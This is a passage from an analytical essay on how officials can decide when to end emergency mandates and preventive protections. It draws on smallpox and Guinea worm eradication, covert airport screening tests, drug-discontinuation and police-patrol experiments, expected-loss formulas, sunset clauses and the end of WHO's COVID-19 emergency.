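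WHO kept some precautions: a smaller smallpox office, a register of rumored cases, a committee of six experts, and a plan to store enough vaccine for 200 million people. It also continued to inspect the laboratories that held the virus and tried to reduce their number. These measures cost little compared with vaccinating whole populations, and storing and testing the vaccine cost only $24,000 a year. They could also be ended, and in 1986 the committee decided that the vaccine reserve was no longer necessary.

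Armies were slower to stop vaccinating soldiers. Many continued for political reasons, although WHO's experts saw no scientific case for it. In several countries, newly vaccinated recruits went home and infected relatives with the vaccine virus.

### Birmingham, 1978

During the two-year count, Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox. She fell ill on August 11, 1978. A doctor noticed her rash a week later and took it for a reaction to medicine. Doctors did not diagnose smallpox until August 24, and she died on September 11. Her mother caught the disease but recovered.

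Parker worked on the floor above a laboratory that kept smallpox virus. Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, described the laboratory as the apparent source, but his team could not establish how the virus had reached her. Magistrates later dismissed a prosecution of the university for safety failings, and the route remained unexplained. H. S. Bedson, the professor in charge of the laboratory, had sat on the commissions that inspected Afghanistan and Pakistan for smallpox in 1976.

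WHO treated the infection like a case imported by a traveler and did not restart the count. Its experts had already excluded contained importations from the rule in 1971, and WHO had treated a similar laboratory escape in London the same way in 1973. The experts had also defined eradication as the end of the illness, not the destruction of the virus. Nobody could check every laboratory freezer in the world, so WHO could never have been confident of meeting a rule that required all stocks to be gone.

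The certificate therefore meant that smallpox had stopped spreading among people, but it did not rule out someone catching it. On July 28, two weeks before Parker fell ill, WHO had warned in its weekly bulletin that laboratories would be the only possible source of infection left, and counted at least 14 that still had the virus, down from at least 76.

A laboratory escape called for a different remedy from natural spread. It made more sense to secure the 14 buildings that held the virus, reduce their number, and keep some vaccine in store than to vaccinate a billion people every few years. By 1984 all known stocks of the virus were in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

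### Guinea worm and the dogs

The campaign against Guinea worm has found it much harder to decide what to look for. People catch this parasite by drinking water that contains its larvae, and about a year later a long worm emerges through the skin. Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues report in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)* that human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024.

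For most of the campaign, success meant no more human cases. But since 2012 it has been clear that dogs, especially in Chad, also carry and spread the worm. There were 664 known animal infections in 2024 and 550 in the first half of 2025, when only one person was infected. Dogs carry the same species of worm as people, and when an infected dog wades into a pond, it can release larvae that infect anyone who drinks the water.

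The independent commission that reviews countries' claims has changed the definition accordingly. WHO's *International Commission for the Certification of Dracunculiasis Eradication* sets out the new rule that no worm may emerge from a person or an animal for at least three consecutive years. The Carter Center (2026), an American charity that leads much of the campaign, adds that once every country is certified, WHO will require three more years of worldwide surveillance before declaring the worm eradicated.

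The change also raised a question about existing certificates. WHO has certified 200 countries, territories and areas, many of them when animals received little attention. According to an article from Britain's Royal Society of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene, extensive searches in the countries certified by then had found no infected animals, but the worm could spread from Chad into certified neighbors.

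### When a new criterion is fair

A critic could say that the Guinea worm campaign changed its goal when it was close to reaching it. The campaign had nearly eliminated human cases when officials added a condition that will take years longer to meet. People who run an emergency body could do the same thing dishonestly, by adding a new requirement whenever they are about to meet the old one.

But the old criterion could no longer show that the worm was gone. A village could have gone three years without a human case while its dogs kept the worm alive, and people could then have caught it again after the campaign ended. Changing a criterion is justified if someone can show that a place could pass the old test while the threat survived.

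The reason for the change also matters. The Guinea worm commission acted because people had found the worm in animals, whereas Ervin's only basis was a search that had found nothing. Finding the threat in a new place is a good reason to search there, but an empty result is a reason to search again only if there is separate evidence that the search was poor. For example, a smallpox team might have reported no scarred children in a district where there must have been some.

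A fair revision also leaves a test that the body can pass. "No worms in people or animals for three years" is harder to meet than the rule it replaced, but just as definite. If WHO had responded to Parker's death by demanding proof that no smallpox virus existed anywhere, it could not have passed the new test.

Officials can also make a criterion too easy. The Guinea worm campaign could have ignored infections in dogs and claimed victory sooner. Health officials faced a similar choice over yellow fever, which the Rockefeller Foundation had chosen for worldwide eradication in 1915. After researchers established in the mid-1930s that the virus also lived in wild animals, officials gave up on eradicating the disease and instead tried to rid the Americas of the mosquito that spread it in cities. They changed the goal openly and for a reason anyone could check.

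### Testing the guard

Searching for the threat tests whether it is still there. An emergency body can also test whether its protection works by sending people to try to get past it. The Department of Homeland Security does this at American airports, where its investigators pose as passengers and try to carry fake bombs or banned weapons through the checkpoints.

In June 2015, ABC News reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 undercover tests. In one test, an investigator set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) attributed the figure to officials who had seen the results. The government has never confirmed it, and the inspector general's public summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger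 Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS OIG, 2015), says that the number of tests and their results are secret. But the inspector general, John Roth, called the results "disappointing and troubling" (The Washington Times, 2015), and the acting head of the screening agency lost his job.

John Pistole, an earlier head of the agency, objected to such tests in 2013, telling Congress that the testers were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly how the screening worked and could hide things better than any real attacker. That would be a good objection if it were true of the 2015 tests, but Techdirt's *TSA* quotes Roth as saying that his testers had no "special knowledge or training."

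No attacker had brought down an airliner from an American airport since September 11, 2001, even though screening was very weak. If checkpoints stopped only 3 attackers in 70, the chance of stopping three in a row would be less than 1 in 12,000, so screeners can hardly have been catching a steady stream of bombers. Either few people tried, or something else stopped them, such as police work or fear of checkpoints they believed were better than they were.

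Evidence that a protective body is ineffective can therefore make it less likely that a threat remains. In the earlier example with three possibilities, ten quiet years left a 34% chance of a live threat, mostly because the body might have been holding one back. If a covert test then proved the body useless, it could not have been holding back a threat, and the chance of a live one would drop to about 5%. The real case is less clear, because a weak checkpoint does not prove that the rest of homeland security is weak.

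Officials usually respond to a failed test by trying to improve the protection, as Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson did in 2015 when he immediately ordered changes. This is sensible if there is other evidence of a threat, but it does not always work. An earlier review found no noticeable improvement in checked-bag screening after the TSA spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* cited a source who put the failure rate at about 80 percent when the inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017.

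If covert tests show that a checkpoint catches almost nothing, removing it should let through few additional attackers among those already willing to try. Removing it might still encourage others to try. Covert tests cannot measure that effect, because the testers come regardless of how good they think the screening is.

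## Removing protection step by step to see whether harm returns

A withdrawal test partly removes protection, for a time or in some places, to see whether harm returns. For example, officials could close a few checkpoints for a time and see whether more people try to attack.

Searches and covert tests give only indirect evidence of what would happen if the mandate ended. A withdrawal test measures that risk directly by lifting the protection on a small scale. A few unprotected years would begin to test the earlier example's assumption that a live threat strikes in one unprotected year out of five.

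A withdrawal test can also be much faster than waiting. Suppose ten similar towns give up their protection for one year, and the threat still exists either in all of them or in none. If it exists, and each town has an independent 20% chance of being hit that year, the chance that none is hit is about 11%. A year without a hit in any of the ten towns would therefore lower a 50% probability that the threat exists to just under 10%. A single unprotected town would need ten years without a hit to provide the same evidence.

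Harm can happen while protection is in place, so a good test compares people or places that lose protection with similar ones that keep it.

### Patients who stopped taking antidepressants

Someone who feels well on antidepressants may be well because of the drug, or may no longer need it. In *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care*, Lewis, Marston and colleagues tested this on 478 patients from 150 general practices in England. About 70 percent had taken antidepressants for at least three years, and all felt well enough to consider stopping.

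In this trial, called ANTLER, researchers randomly assigned 238 patients to continue the drug and 240 to stop. Most of those who stopped took half their usual dose daily for a month, then the same half dose every other day for a month, and then a placebo. The capsules looked identical so that patients and doctors would not know who was still getting the drug.

Over 52 weeks, 56 percent of the patients in the stopping group relapsed, compared with 39 percent of those in the continuing group. Stopping therefore probably accounted for only about one extra relapse for every six patients. Without the continuing group for comparison, a doctor might have blamed stopping for all the relapses. The other 44 percent of the stopping group did not relapse during the year. The protection was therefore necessary for only some patients, though the averages do not show which ones.

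The result also depended on when symptoms were measured. After 12 weeks, the stopping group scored about two points worse on a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms, but after a year the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. By then, 39 percent of that group had gone back to an antidepressant prescribed by their own doctor, which Lewis and colleagues suggest may explain why the gap closed. Someone who had measured symptoms only at the end could have concluded that stopping made no difference.

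The results apply to people who wanted to try stopping. The researchers invited more than 23,000 patients and enrolled about 2 percent of them.

### Police beats without routine patrols

In the early 1970s, police officers in Kansas City, Missouri, began to question whether driving around in marked cars prevented crime. *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) describes how the department tested this from October 1972 to September 1973. The researchers matched 15 beats, the areas assigned to patrol cars, in groups of three by crime, income and other characteristics. In each group, one beat lost its routine patrol, one kept the usual single car, and one got two to three times the usual patrol.

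The researchers used police records and also surveyed about 1,200 households and 110 businesses, because many victims never report a crime. They found no significant differences between the three kinds of beat in burglary, car theft, robbery or vandalism, or in how afraid people were. The city's police chief, Joseph McNamara, concluded that routine patrol in marked cars had "little value" in preventing crime.

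"No significant difference" means that chance could easily explain the differences, which is likely with only 15 beats to compare. Sherman and Weisburd (1992), in *Does Patrol Prevent Crime?*, point out that reported outdoor robberies rose by an average of 300 percent in the beats with reduced patrol, and that even this was not statistically significant. The numbers were very small, with a difference of less than one robbery a month.

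It is also unclear how much protection the department removed. Police still answered calls in the beats without patrols, and specialized units still worked there. Richard Larson, an early critic, argued that the calls alone brought in almost as many police cars as a normal patrol would have. *A response to "what happened to patrol operations in Kansas City?"* (Pate, Kelling and Brown, 1975) disputed his criticisms, but nobody had independently measured how much time police spent in each beat. The department had already suspended a first attempt in August 1972 because it was short of officers and some were breaking the rules.

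Weisburd, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Does police patrol in large areas prevent crime?*, reanalyzed the original crime data, combining offenses into broad categories to make an effect easier to detect. They found signs that patrol modestly reduced crime, though they call their results "not unequivocal." Because of doubts about what had happened in the beats that lost their patrols, they left those beats out and compared extra patrol with normal patrol. Their study therefore improves the evidence on adding patrols but provides little evidence on removing them.

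The Kansas City experiment probably missed a modest effect. The College of Policing (2025), the professional body for police in England and Wales, judges that there is very strong evidence that more patrols over large areas reduce crime. The Kansas City result is better described as showing that removing routine patrol made no difference large enough for that experiment to detect.

### Japan's whooping cough vaccine

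Japan withdrew a protective measure without setting out to run a test. It had vaccinated children against whooping cough since 1947, and in 1974 it had 393 cases and no deaths, according to figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that ContagionLive's *Pertussis and Other Diseases Could Return If Vaccination Rates Lag* reports. Opponents of the vaccine said it was no longer necessary because there was "practically no more pertussis in the community." (Pertussis is the medical name for whooping cough.)

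Japan suspended pertussis vaccination after two infants died within 24 hours of being vaccinated, and later allowed it only for children over two. Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues (1998), in *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control*, report that the share of infants vaccinated fell from nearly 80 percent in 1974 to 10 percent in 1976. In 1979 Japan had a pertussis epidemic with more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths.

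The whooping cough vaccine had been preventing a disease that was still a threat, and its opponents had mistaken the low risk with vaccination for a low risk without it. Japan had no comparison group, so its epidemic alone could have been a coincidence. But Gangarosa and colleagues found a similar pattern elsewhere. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common in countries that kept vaccination high, such as Hungary and Poland, than in countries where opposition disrupted it. These ratios are rough because countries differed in how well they counted cases, but poor counting is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

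In 1981 Japan began replacing the old vaccine with one that caused fewer side effects, and cases fell sharply. The epidemic therefore did not prove that the old vaccine was the best available protection. A withdrawal test can show that people need some protection without showing that they need the existing kind.

### What makes a test safe

A withdrawal test is reasonably safe if the harm would appear soon, stay local, be reversible and show up in measurements that people are already taking.

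Removing protection step by step can reveal harm only if the harm appears while the test is still running. Half of the relapses in ANTLER's stopping group came within about 13 weeks, well within the planned year. In Japan, the epidemic came three years after infant vaccination fell to 10 percent. As with diphtheria, the number of unprotected children grew only as more were born each year. If Japan had stopped vaccinating for a one-year trial, it might have concluded that stopping was safe.

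If a harm can spread, removing protection in one place as a test endangers people elsewhere and makes the result harder to interpret. An infected child can infect people in the next town, whereas a burglary in one police beat does not cause burglaries across the city. An unvaccinated town surrounded by vaccinated ones may also stay healthy only because the disease rarely reaches it, in which case its health is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole country stopped vaccinating.

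A test is reversible only if the protection can be restored and people can recover from the harm that occurs before anyone reacts. Many of the patients in ANTLER could return to their drugs and recover. Japan could resume vaccination, but 41 people had already died.

The people running a test need to measure both the harm and how much protection they have actually removed. They should also agree beforehand what result would make them stop. Kansas City's police checked crime figures every week and had agreed to suspend their experiment if crime rose noticeably in a beat without patrols. They never suspended it, so the increase in outdoor robberies apparently did not count as noticeable. A numerical threshold, such as two extra robberies a month, would have been clearer.

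### Results that mislead

Protection can have an effect for some time after it ends. In a later experiment in Minneapolis, police added patrols at 55 of 110 high-crime places, and this time observers measured how long the police were there. According to *General deterrent effects of police patrol in crime "hot spots"* (1995), crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent, and observers saw half as much disorder as in the other 55 places. The department officially cut the extra patrols by a third for the summer, but Sherman and Weisburd found in their early analysis that the effect on crime calls lasted about six more weeks. They suggest that offenders need time to notice the police have gone. A test confined to those six weeks would have made the extra patrols look unnecessary.

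An intelligent adversary may notice immediately that a protection has been removed and deliberately wait to attack. If a government announces that it will suspend border checks for six months, a terrorist group does best to wait until the suspension becomes permanent. Keeping the end date secret, or running the test for longer than a group could easily wait, would reduce this problem. An official could also use this possibility to dismiss any reassuring result, as Earl Warren did in 1942, unless he says before the test how long he thinks an adversary could wait.

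Stopping can itself also cause harm, which makes the protection look more necessary than it was. After 12 weeks, patients in ANTLER's stopping group reported an average of 3.1 new or worse symptoms of the kind that withdrawal causes, compared with 1.3 in the continuing group. Withdrawal can disturb sleep and mood, and those symptoms also counted toward a relapse. The researchers reduced the problem by tapering the dose and leaving out two drugs known for severe withdrawal symptoms, but some relapses may still have been withdrawal.

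*Withdrawal of unnecessary antidepressant medication* reports a Dutch trial in which 26 percent of the patients who were advised to stop their medication relapsed, compared with 13 percent of the comparison group. But only 6 percent of the advised patients managed to stop, slightly fewer than in the comparison group, and the extra relapses were not associated with stopping. The advice may have unsettled people, or the difference may have been due to chance, since there were only 28 relapses in all. Either way, someone who saw only the relapse figures would have overestimated how much the drugs were protecting patients.

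Ending a legal restriction can also release a backlog of measures it had blocked, such as the Texas voter identification law that was on hold until *Shelby County*. Harm may therefore be unusually high in the first months after a restriction ends.

### Gambling with a catastrophe

Some officers in Kansas City objected that the experiment would tamper with citizens' lives and property. The objection is much stronger when the feared harm is a catastrophe. Its supporters say that nobody may expose people to a disaster merely to find out whether it would happen.

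In the earlier example, removing all the protection for one year, after ten quiet ones, would raise that year's chance of disaster from about 0.5% to about 9.5%. If the year passed quietly, the probability of a live threat would fall only from about 47.5% to about 42%. Few people would accept an extra nine-point risk of catastrophe for so little information.

The usual reply is that most mandates combine several powers, so officials can withdraw them one at a time, starting with the least dangerous to lose. Kansas City removed routine patrols but kept officers available for emergency calls. Doctors taper drugs on the same principle. If harm starts to return, the remaining powers should limit it while officials restore the one they removed.

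Proposing to remove protections step by step is a good reply for many mandates, and it puts the burden of proof on defenders who refuse every test. Someone who believes that ending airport screening would be disastrous can still agree to try dropping one rule about what passengers may carry. But the reply has a serious weakness when several protections guard against the same threat.

Suppose that ten attackers try each year and must pass three separate checks, each of which stops 90% of those who reach it.

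| Checks in place | Attackers who get through each year, on average | Chance of a year with no successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 35% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% |

Removing one check makes the risk ten times as high, but the next year will probably still pass without a successful attack. If officials concluded from that year that they could safely remove another check, they would then face about a two-in-three chance of a successful attack within a year.

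Policing shows a similar gap between partial and nearly complete withdrawal. Removing routine patrol in Kansas City, while police still answered calls, made little visible difference. When Montreal's police went on strike in 1969, burglaries rose 13-fold and bank robberies 50-fold, according to Sherman and Weisburd. A strike is sudden and widely known, so it probably causes more crime than a gradual withdrawal would. Still, nobody could have predicted Montreal's experience from the Kansas City test.

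Officials can partly solve this by counting the attackers the remaining checks catch, instead of waiting for one to succeed. With all three checks in place, only about one attacker a year gets past the first. If officials remove the first check, all ten reach the second, and the guards there should notice the increase while most attacks are still failing. This method requires protections that detect attackers as well as stop them. It would not work for a measure that only deters people, because nobody can count attacks that are never attempted.

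Gradual withdrawal can also take too long to be useful. If harm takes three years to appear, as it did in Japan, a body with ten powers would need thirty years to test them one by one. During that time, it could satisfy its critics by giving up powers it hardly used, while leaving the important ones untested.

Testing a mandate by removing protection step by step fails completely if even the safest available step could allow an irreversible catastrophe. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance of a disaster without protection is below 1 in 1,000, officials would need about 3,000 unprotected years without one. They could get those from 300 towns in ten years if the harm stayed local and the towns' risks were independent. But for a threat to the whole world, such as the one that limits on advanced AI are meant to prevent, officials have only one world to observe, and a single failed test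 could make further tests impossible.

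## Ending a mandate when proof is unavailable

Officials who cannot safely test a mandate still have to decide whether to renew it. If they end it while the threat is live, a disaster may follow. If they keep it after the threat has gone, it continues to cost money and restrict freedom, and somebody may abuse the powers. A sensible decision has to weigh both mistakes, although defenders of a mandate talk mostly about ending too early and critics about ending too late.

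### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the threat is live. Continuing the mandate for another year costs c and carries a chance a that someone abuses the powers, which would do harm A. The values of c, a and A are the same whether or not the threat is live. Ending the mandate does no harm if the threat has gone, but if the threat is live, it adds h to the yearly chance of a disaster that would do harm L.

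The expected yearly cost is therefore c + aA for continuing and p × h × L for ending. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

p* = (c + aA) / (hL)

If p is above p*, officials should continue the mandate, and if it is below, they should end it.

Suppose a body costs $2 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of an abuse that would do $300 billion of harm. Continuing its mandate then has an expected cost of $2 billion + 0.01 × $300 billion, or $5 billion a year. If the threat is live, ending the mandate would add five percentage points to the yearly chance of a $1,000 billion disaster, an expected cost of 0.05 × $1,000 billion, or $50 billion a year. The two options break even when the probability that the threat is live is 5/50, or 10%.

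An official who puts the chance of a live threat at 8% should therefore end this mandate. About one time in twelve, the threat would still be live, and after a disaster hardly anyone would believe he had decided well. But the formula only requires the probability to be low enough, and he can meet that condition without proof that the threat has gone.

Three empty searches like the one in the earlier example would lower a 50% probability to below 10%, whereas waiting under protection would take more than two centuries to do the same.

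The answer also depends heavily on disputed numbers. Leaving out abuse lowers p* from 10% to 4%. If ending the mandate would add only one percentage point to the yearly risk, p* rises to 50%, and if it would add twenty, p* falls to 2.5%. Officials can find c in a budget, but h is the difference between the risk without the mandate and the risk under it, which they can't infer from a quiet period. So two people can agree on how likely the threat is and still disagree about ending the mandate.

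### When the loss is infinite

Some people say that a disaster such as human extinction would be infinitely bad. If so, L is infinite and p* is zero, so officials should continue the mandate at any probability above zero. Searches that find nothing never bring the probability to zero, so no realistic evidence could then end the mandate.

An enormous but finite loss does not have this effect. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the table shows how many empty searches, each with 60% sensitivity, would lower the probability from 50% to below the break-even point.

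| Harm of a disaster (L) | Break-even probability | Empty searches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 11 |
| Infinite | 0% | No number is enough |

If the disaster would be ten times worse, officials need only two or three more searches. In practice they may need more, because every search might miss a live threat for the same reason. If the chance of that is 1%, repeating the search cannot bring the probability of a live threat below about 1%. With a loss of 1,000,000, officials would then need a different kind of search.

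If a possible loss is treated as infinite, comparing expected losses also can't show whether continuing or ending the mandate is worse. The mandate rarely removes all the risk, and even a tiny chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite, so both options would be infinitely bad. The same reasoning would justify a new mandate against every other threat with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction.

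Someone who still wants to treat extinction this way has to say how bad a permanent dictatorship would be, since emergency powers might help someone set one up. If the two losses are equally great, A equals L and the formula becomes:

p* = c/(hL) + a/h

As L grows, the yearly burden matters less and p* approaches a/h. If a is 1% and h is 5%, that limit is 20%, twice the original threshold. One percent a year is probably too high an estimate of the risk of permanent dictatorship in most democracies. If a is 0.1%, p* would be about 2%, and five searches that find nothing would be enough to end the mandate.

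Evidence can again justify ending the mandate, because the decision now depends on how likely each catastrophe is. If permanent misuse were more likely each year than the disaster that the mandate prevents, p* would be above 100%, and officials should end the mandate even if they were certain the threat was live. Defenders can respond by making misuse less likely, for example by narrowing the body's powers. But a is about as hard to measure as h, and people who distrust the government will give a much higher figure for it than people in the government will.

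### What a year of waiting is worth

Officials who are unsure often want to wait another year before deciding. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models a politician deciding whether to close an agency, who learns about it only from occasional failures. A closed agency is almost impossible to recreate, so waiting to learn more has some value. The model predicts that politicians will leave a new agency alone at first and close it, if at all, after they have learned about it. Among American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the yearly risk of closure was highest five years after the start.

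Waiting is valuable because of what can be learned in the meantime. Suppose that p is 8% in the example, that nobody can restore the mandate once it ends, and that the decision matters for ten years. Ending the mandate at once has an expected cost of 4 a year, or 40 in total. Waiting a year and then ending the mandate regardless of what was learned has an expected cost of 5 for the first year and 36 for the other nine, or 41 in total.

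Now suppose officials spend that year on a search with 60% sensitivity and end the mandate only if it finds nothing. The year under the mandate adds 5 to the expected loss. There is a 4.8% chance that they find the threat and keep the mandate for nine more years, at a loss of 45, which adds about 2. There is a 3.2% chance that they miss a live threat and end the mandate, which adds about 14. The total expected loss is about 22, little more than half that of ending the mandate at once.

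If officials only watch for a disaster, a method that had a sensitivity of 1% under good protection, the total is 40.7, which is still worse than ending the mandate at once. Officials who ask for another year should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn during it.

In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians learn because failing agencies get into the news. An emergency body in a quiet period produces no such news, so its overseers may know little more in the fifth year than in the first.

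### Sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, the people who want a mandate to continue have to act. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets a yearly deadline for American national emergencies and gives Congress a way to overturn a declaration, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. The act has not kept emergencies short. Fortune (2019) reports that presidents had declared 58 since 1979, and that 31 were still in effect in January 2019.

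The oldest emergency declared under the National Emergencies Act began on November 14, 1979, when President Jimmy Carter blocked Iranian government property after the seizure of American hostages in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency was still in effect in June 2026, when the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) listed it first.

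Trump (2025), in *Notice—Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, extended the emergency into its forty-seventh year, explaining that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two governments were still carrying out their agreements of January 1981. Biden (2024) had given the same reasons word for word in a notice with the same title. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025) records that, on the day of his Iran notice, Trump also continued two other emergencies, over weapons of mass destruction and over investments in certain Chinese companies.

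Someone could at least check whether relations with Iran are normal. But two countries can have bad relations for decades without an emergency, and that condition has little to do with the hostages. The United States has a separate emergency over Iran, dating from 1995, which the president continued in March 2026. In the Federal Register notice, he does claim a continuing threat, including from terrorist groups and Iran's Revolutionary Guard. So even if the older emergency ended, the government would still have one in force against Iran.

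One weakness of the act is that the president both holds the powers and decides whether to renew them. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the vote, so in practice the burden falls on those who want to end it, who normally need two-thirds of both houses.

Letting a legislature decide may not be enough either. Ackerman (2004) notes in *The Emergency Constitution* that Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its creation. Each declaration could last no more than a year, but a simple majority of parliament could renew it indefinitely.

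Lawmakers could forbid renewal altogether. In the Roman Republic, a dictator appointed in a crisis could serve for at most six months, and Ackerman reports that none of about ninety dictators in three centuries broke the rule. Such a limit is harder to apply to a preventive mandate, because nobody knows at the start when the danger will pass. The Senate's Y2K committee could close on schedule because its danger had a known date. Without one, a fixed end date may fall while the threat is live, but allowing easy extensions may make the date a formality.

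France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, renewed it several times, and let it expire in 2017. But just before it expired, Parliament moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law, according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*. These included powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant, close places of worship and control security perimeters.

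A sunset clause on the emergency could not stop Parliament from keeping emergency powers by passing another law. The change dropped some powers and put the others through a legislative debate, so it was better than another automatic renewal. But anyone who counted only declared emergencies would have overestimated how much France had given up. A sunset clause should therefore name the powers it ends, and lawmakers should have to justify each one they want to keep.

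Statistical evidence on sunset clauses is mixed. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 American federal bodies founded between 1933 and 1936, during the Great Depression. The 11 with a sunset clause lasted about 22 years on average, and the others about 30. After allowing for other differences, the researchers found no significant effect of the clause on survival.

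The study covered so few sunset clauses that it could easily have missed an effect on closure. Its estimates are compatible with anything from a 30% lower yearly risk of closure to a risk four times as high. The study also suggests that a clause might help a body survive, because critics may not bother to attack something that is due to close anyway, which gives its staff time to find a new purpose.

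### Rising majorities

Ackerman, a Yale law professor, wanted to make emergency powers harder to renew over time. Under his proposal for emergencies after terrorist attacks, the executive could act alone for a week or two, until the legislature had time to vote. A simple majority could then authorize the emergency for two or three months. Continuing it would take 60 percent of the votes for the next two months, 70 percent for the two after that, and 80 percent for each two-month extension from then on.

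Ackerman thought this would change how politicians behaved from the start. A president who knew that he would soon need the opposition's votes would use his powers more carefully. Legislators who doubted the emergency could support it right after an attack, when opposing it would be politically dangerous, and vote against it later. Ackerman imagines a senator who has voted twice to continue the emergency and then says that "enough is enough." The emergency then ends, even though the vote is 79 to 21 in favor of continuing it.

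Some evidence suggests that enough legislators would be willing to do this. Ackerman cites a civil liberties group's scorecard on which 115 members of the House had sided with the group on 80 percent of fifteen issues. That is 26 percent of the House, more than the fifth needed to block a renewal at the last stage. But the same Congress had passed the USA PATRIOT Act by a huge margin after September 11, so the scorecard is a weak guide to how those members would vote in a panic.

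Ackerman's rule would stop a bare majority from renewing an emergency out of habit. But the required majority rises whether or not the threat has faded. Suppose all 100 senators think the threat has a 40% chance of being live, and renewal needs 80 votes. If 79 senators would keep the mandate at any chance above 10%, and the other 21 only above 50%, the 21 can end it. The risk of losing a mandate that is still needed is greatest when protection works well, because Ackerman expects 80% majorities to last only if terrorists keep striking successfully.

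He could accept this because he thought terrorism did not threaten the existence of Western democracies. In his view, emergency powers existed to reassure a frightened public for a few months, after which ordinary criminal law would be enough. Ending them early would therefore do fairly little harm, but the same timetable would be reckless for a threat that could destroy a country.

Lawmakers could adapt the idea by returning to a simple majority whenever independent investigators find new evidence of the threat. The 80 percent rule would then apply only to mandates with no recent evidence to support them.

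### Exit criteria and the end of the COVID-19 emergency

Exit criteria connect the end of a mandate to the danger more directly than a date or a vote can. The World Health Organization had such criteria for COVID-19, which it declared an international emergency in January 2020. By definition, the emergency could continue only while the outbreak was an extraordinary event, posed a risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially needed a coordinated response.

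In January 2023, WHO's director-general continued the emergency, although his expert committee thought the pandemic was probably at a transition point (*Statement on the fourteenth meeting*, 2023). He ended it on May 5. WHO (2023) explains that the committee had seen deaths and admissions to hospital and intensive care fall, and that immunity from infection and vaccination was high. WHO still rated the global risk as high and expected the virus to keep spreading and evolving, but the committee no longer considered this unusual or unexpected.

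WHO therefore ended the emergency while the threat was certainly live. In the formula, p was 100%, but h had become small because immunity and vaccines would remain. If a mandate costs 5 a year and the possible loss is 1,000, the mandate is not justified when it lowers the yearly risk by less than half a percentage point, even if the threat is certain.

Officials had much better evidence than they would have in a quiet period. People were still catching the virus, so WHO could see how severe it was. Many governments had already lifted most of their own restrictions, which served as a rough test of withdrawing them.

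The criteria also left a lot to judgment. No number defines an extraordinary event, so a committee that wanted to continue in May could probably have found a reason. A numerical criterion would give officials less freedom, but the people who write it may not yet understand the threat, as happened with Guinea worm. Officials therefore need a way to change a criterion, which they could misuse to avoid stopping.

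One safeguard is to name in advance an outside panel that must approve any change to the criterion for ending the mandate. The existing criterion stays in place if officials cannot convince the panel that it could miss a continuing threat.

### Ending the powers but continuing to watch

WHO kept monitoring COVID-19 after it ended the emergency. It asked countries to keep reporting deaths and variants, test wastewater, and combine this work with their monitoring of other respiratory viruses. The director-general could also reconvene the emergency committee. WHO had done much the same after smallpox.

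Monitoring lets officials end the burdensome part of a mandate without being certain that they are right. If it detects the threat early enough to restore the powers before a disaster, ending them adds less risk, so h is smaller and p* is higher. If good monitoring cut h in the example from 5% to 1%, officials could end the powers at any probability below 50%, as long as the monitoring itself cost very little.

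But monitoring may not last once the emergency is over. The director-general said that countries were reporting much less to WHO even before he ended the emergency, and governments that no longer feel threatened have less reason to pay for monitoring. Monitoring also doesn't help if a disaster develops faster than officials can respond. And for some threats, monitoring is itself the power that people want to end. A health agency can test sewage without learning who is infected, but a security service that looks for terrorists usually has to watch particular people.

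### An official sceptic

Most emergency bodies employ nobody whose job is to argue that the danger has passed, though many of their staff can explain why it persists. After Y2K, Quiggin called for official sceptics as a remedy. To be useful, a sceptic would need access to secret evidence, a salary from outside the body, and the right to publish a case for ending each power before lawmakers vote on renewal.

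The doubters on WHO's smallpox commissions played a similar part, since they could examine the evidence without having to defend earlier decisions about it.

A permanent sceptic might not stay independent. He would depend on the emergency body for most of his information, and he would get more blame for a disaster after an early ending than for a mandate that ran ten years too long. Colleagues could also learn to ignore someone the government pays to disagree.

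French judges had more power than a sceptic would, because they could overturn emergency measures. France's highest administrative court said that such measures deserved the strictest review, yet according to Temple University, courts often applied a lower standard to nearly half of them. A right to object is therefore not enough. Lawmakers could make a sceptic harder to ignore by requiring the body to answer his report in public and both sides to record predictions that people could check later.

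### How often agencies close

Kaufman (1976) began *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* with the old belief that government agencies never die. Boin and colleagues report that he studied American federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 15 percent had disappeared by 1973.

That low figure is weak evidence about emergency bodies. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, notes that Kaufman's data left out any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973, so a body set up for the Second World War and closed afterwards would not appear. Kaufman acknowledged that his sample favored long-lived agencies.

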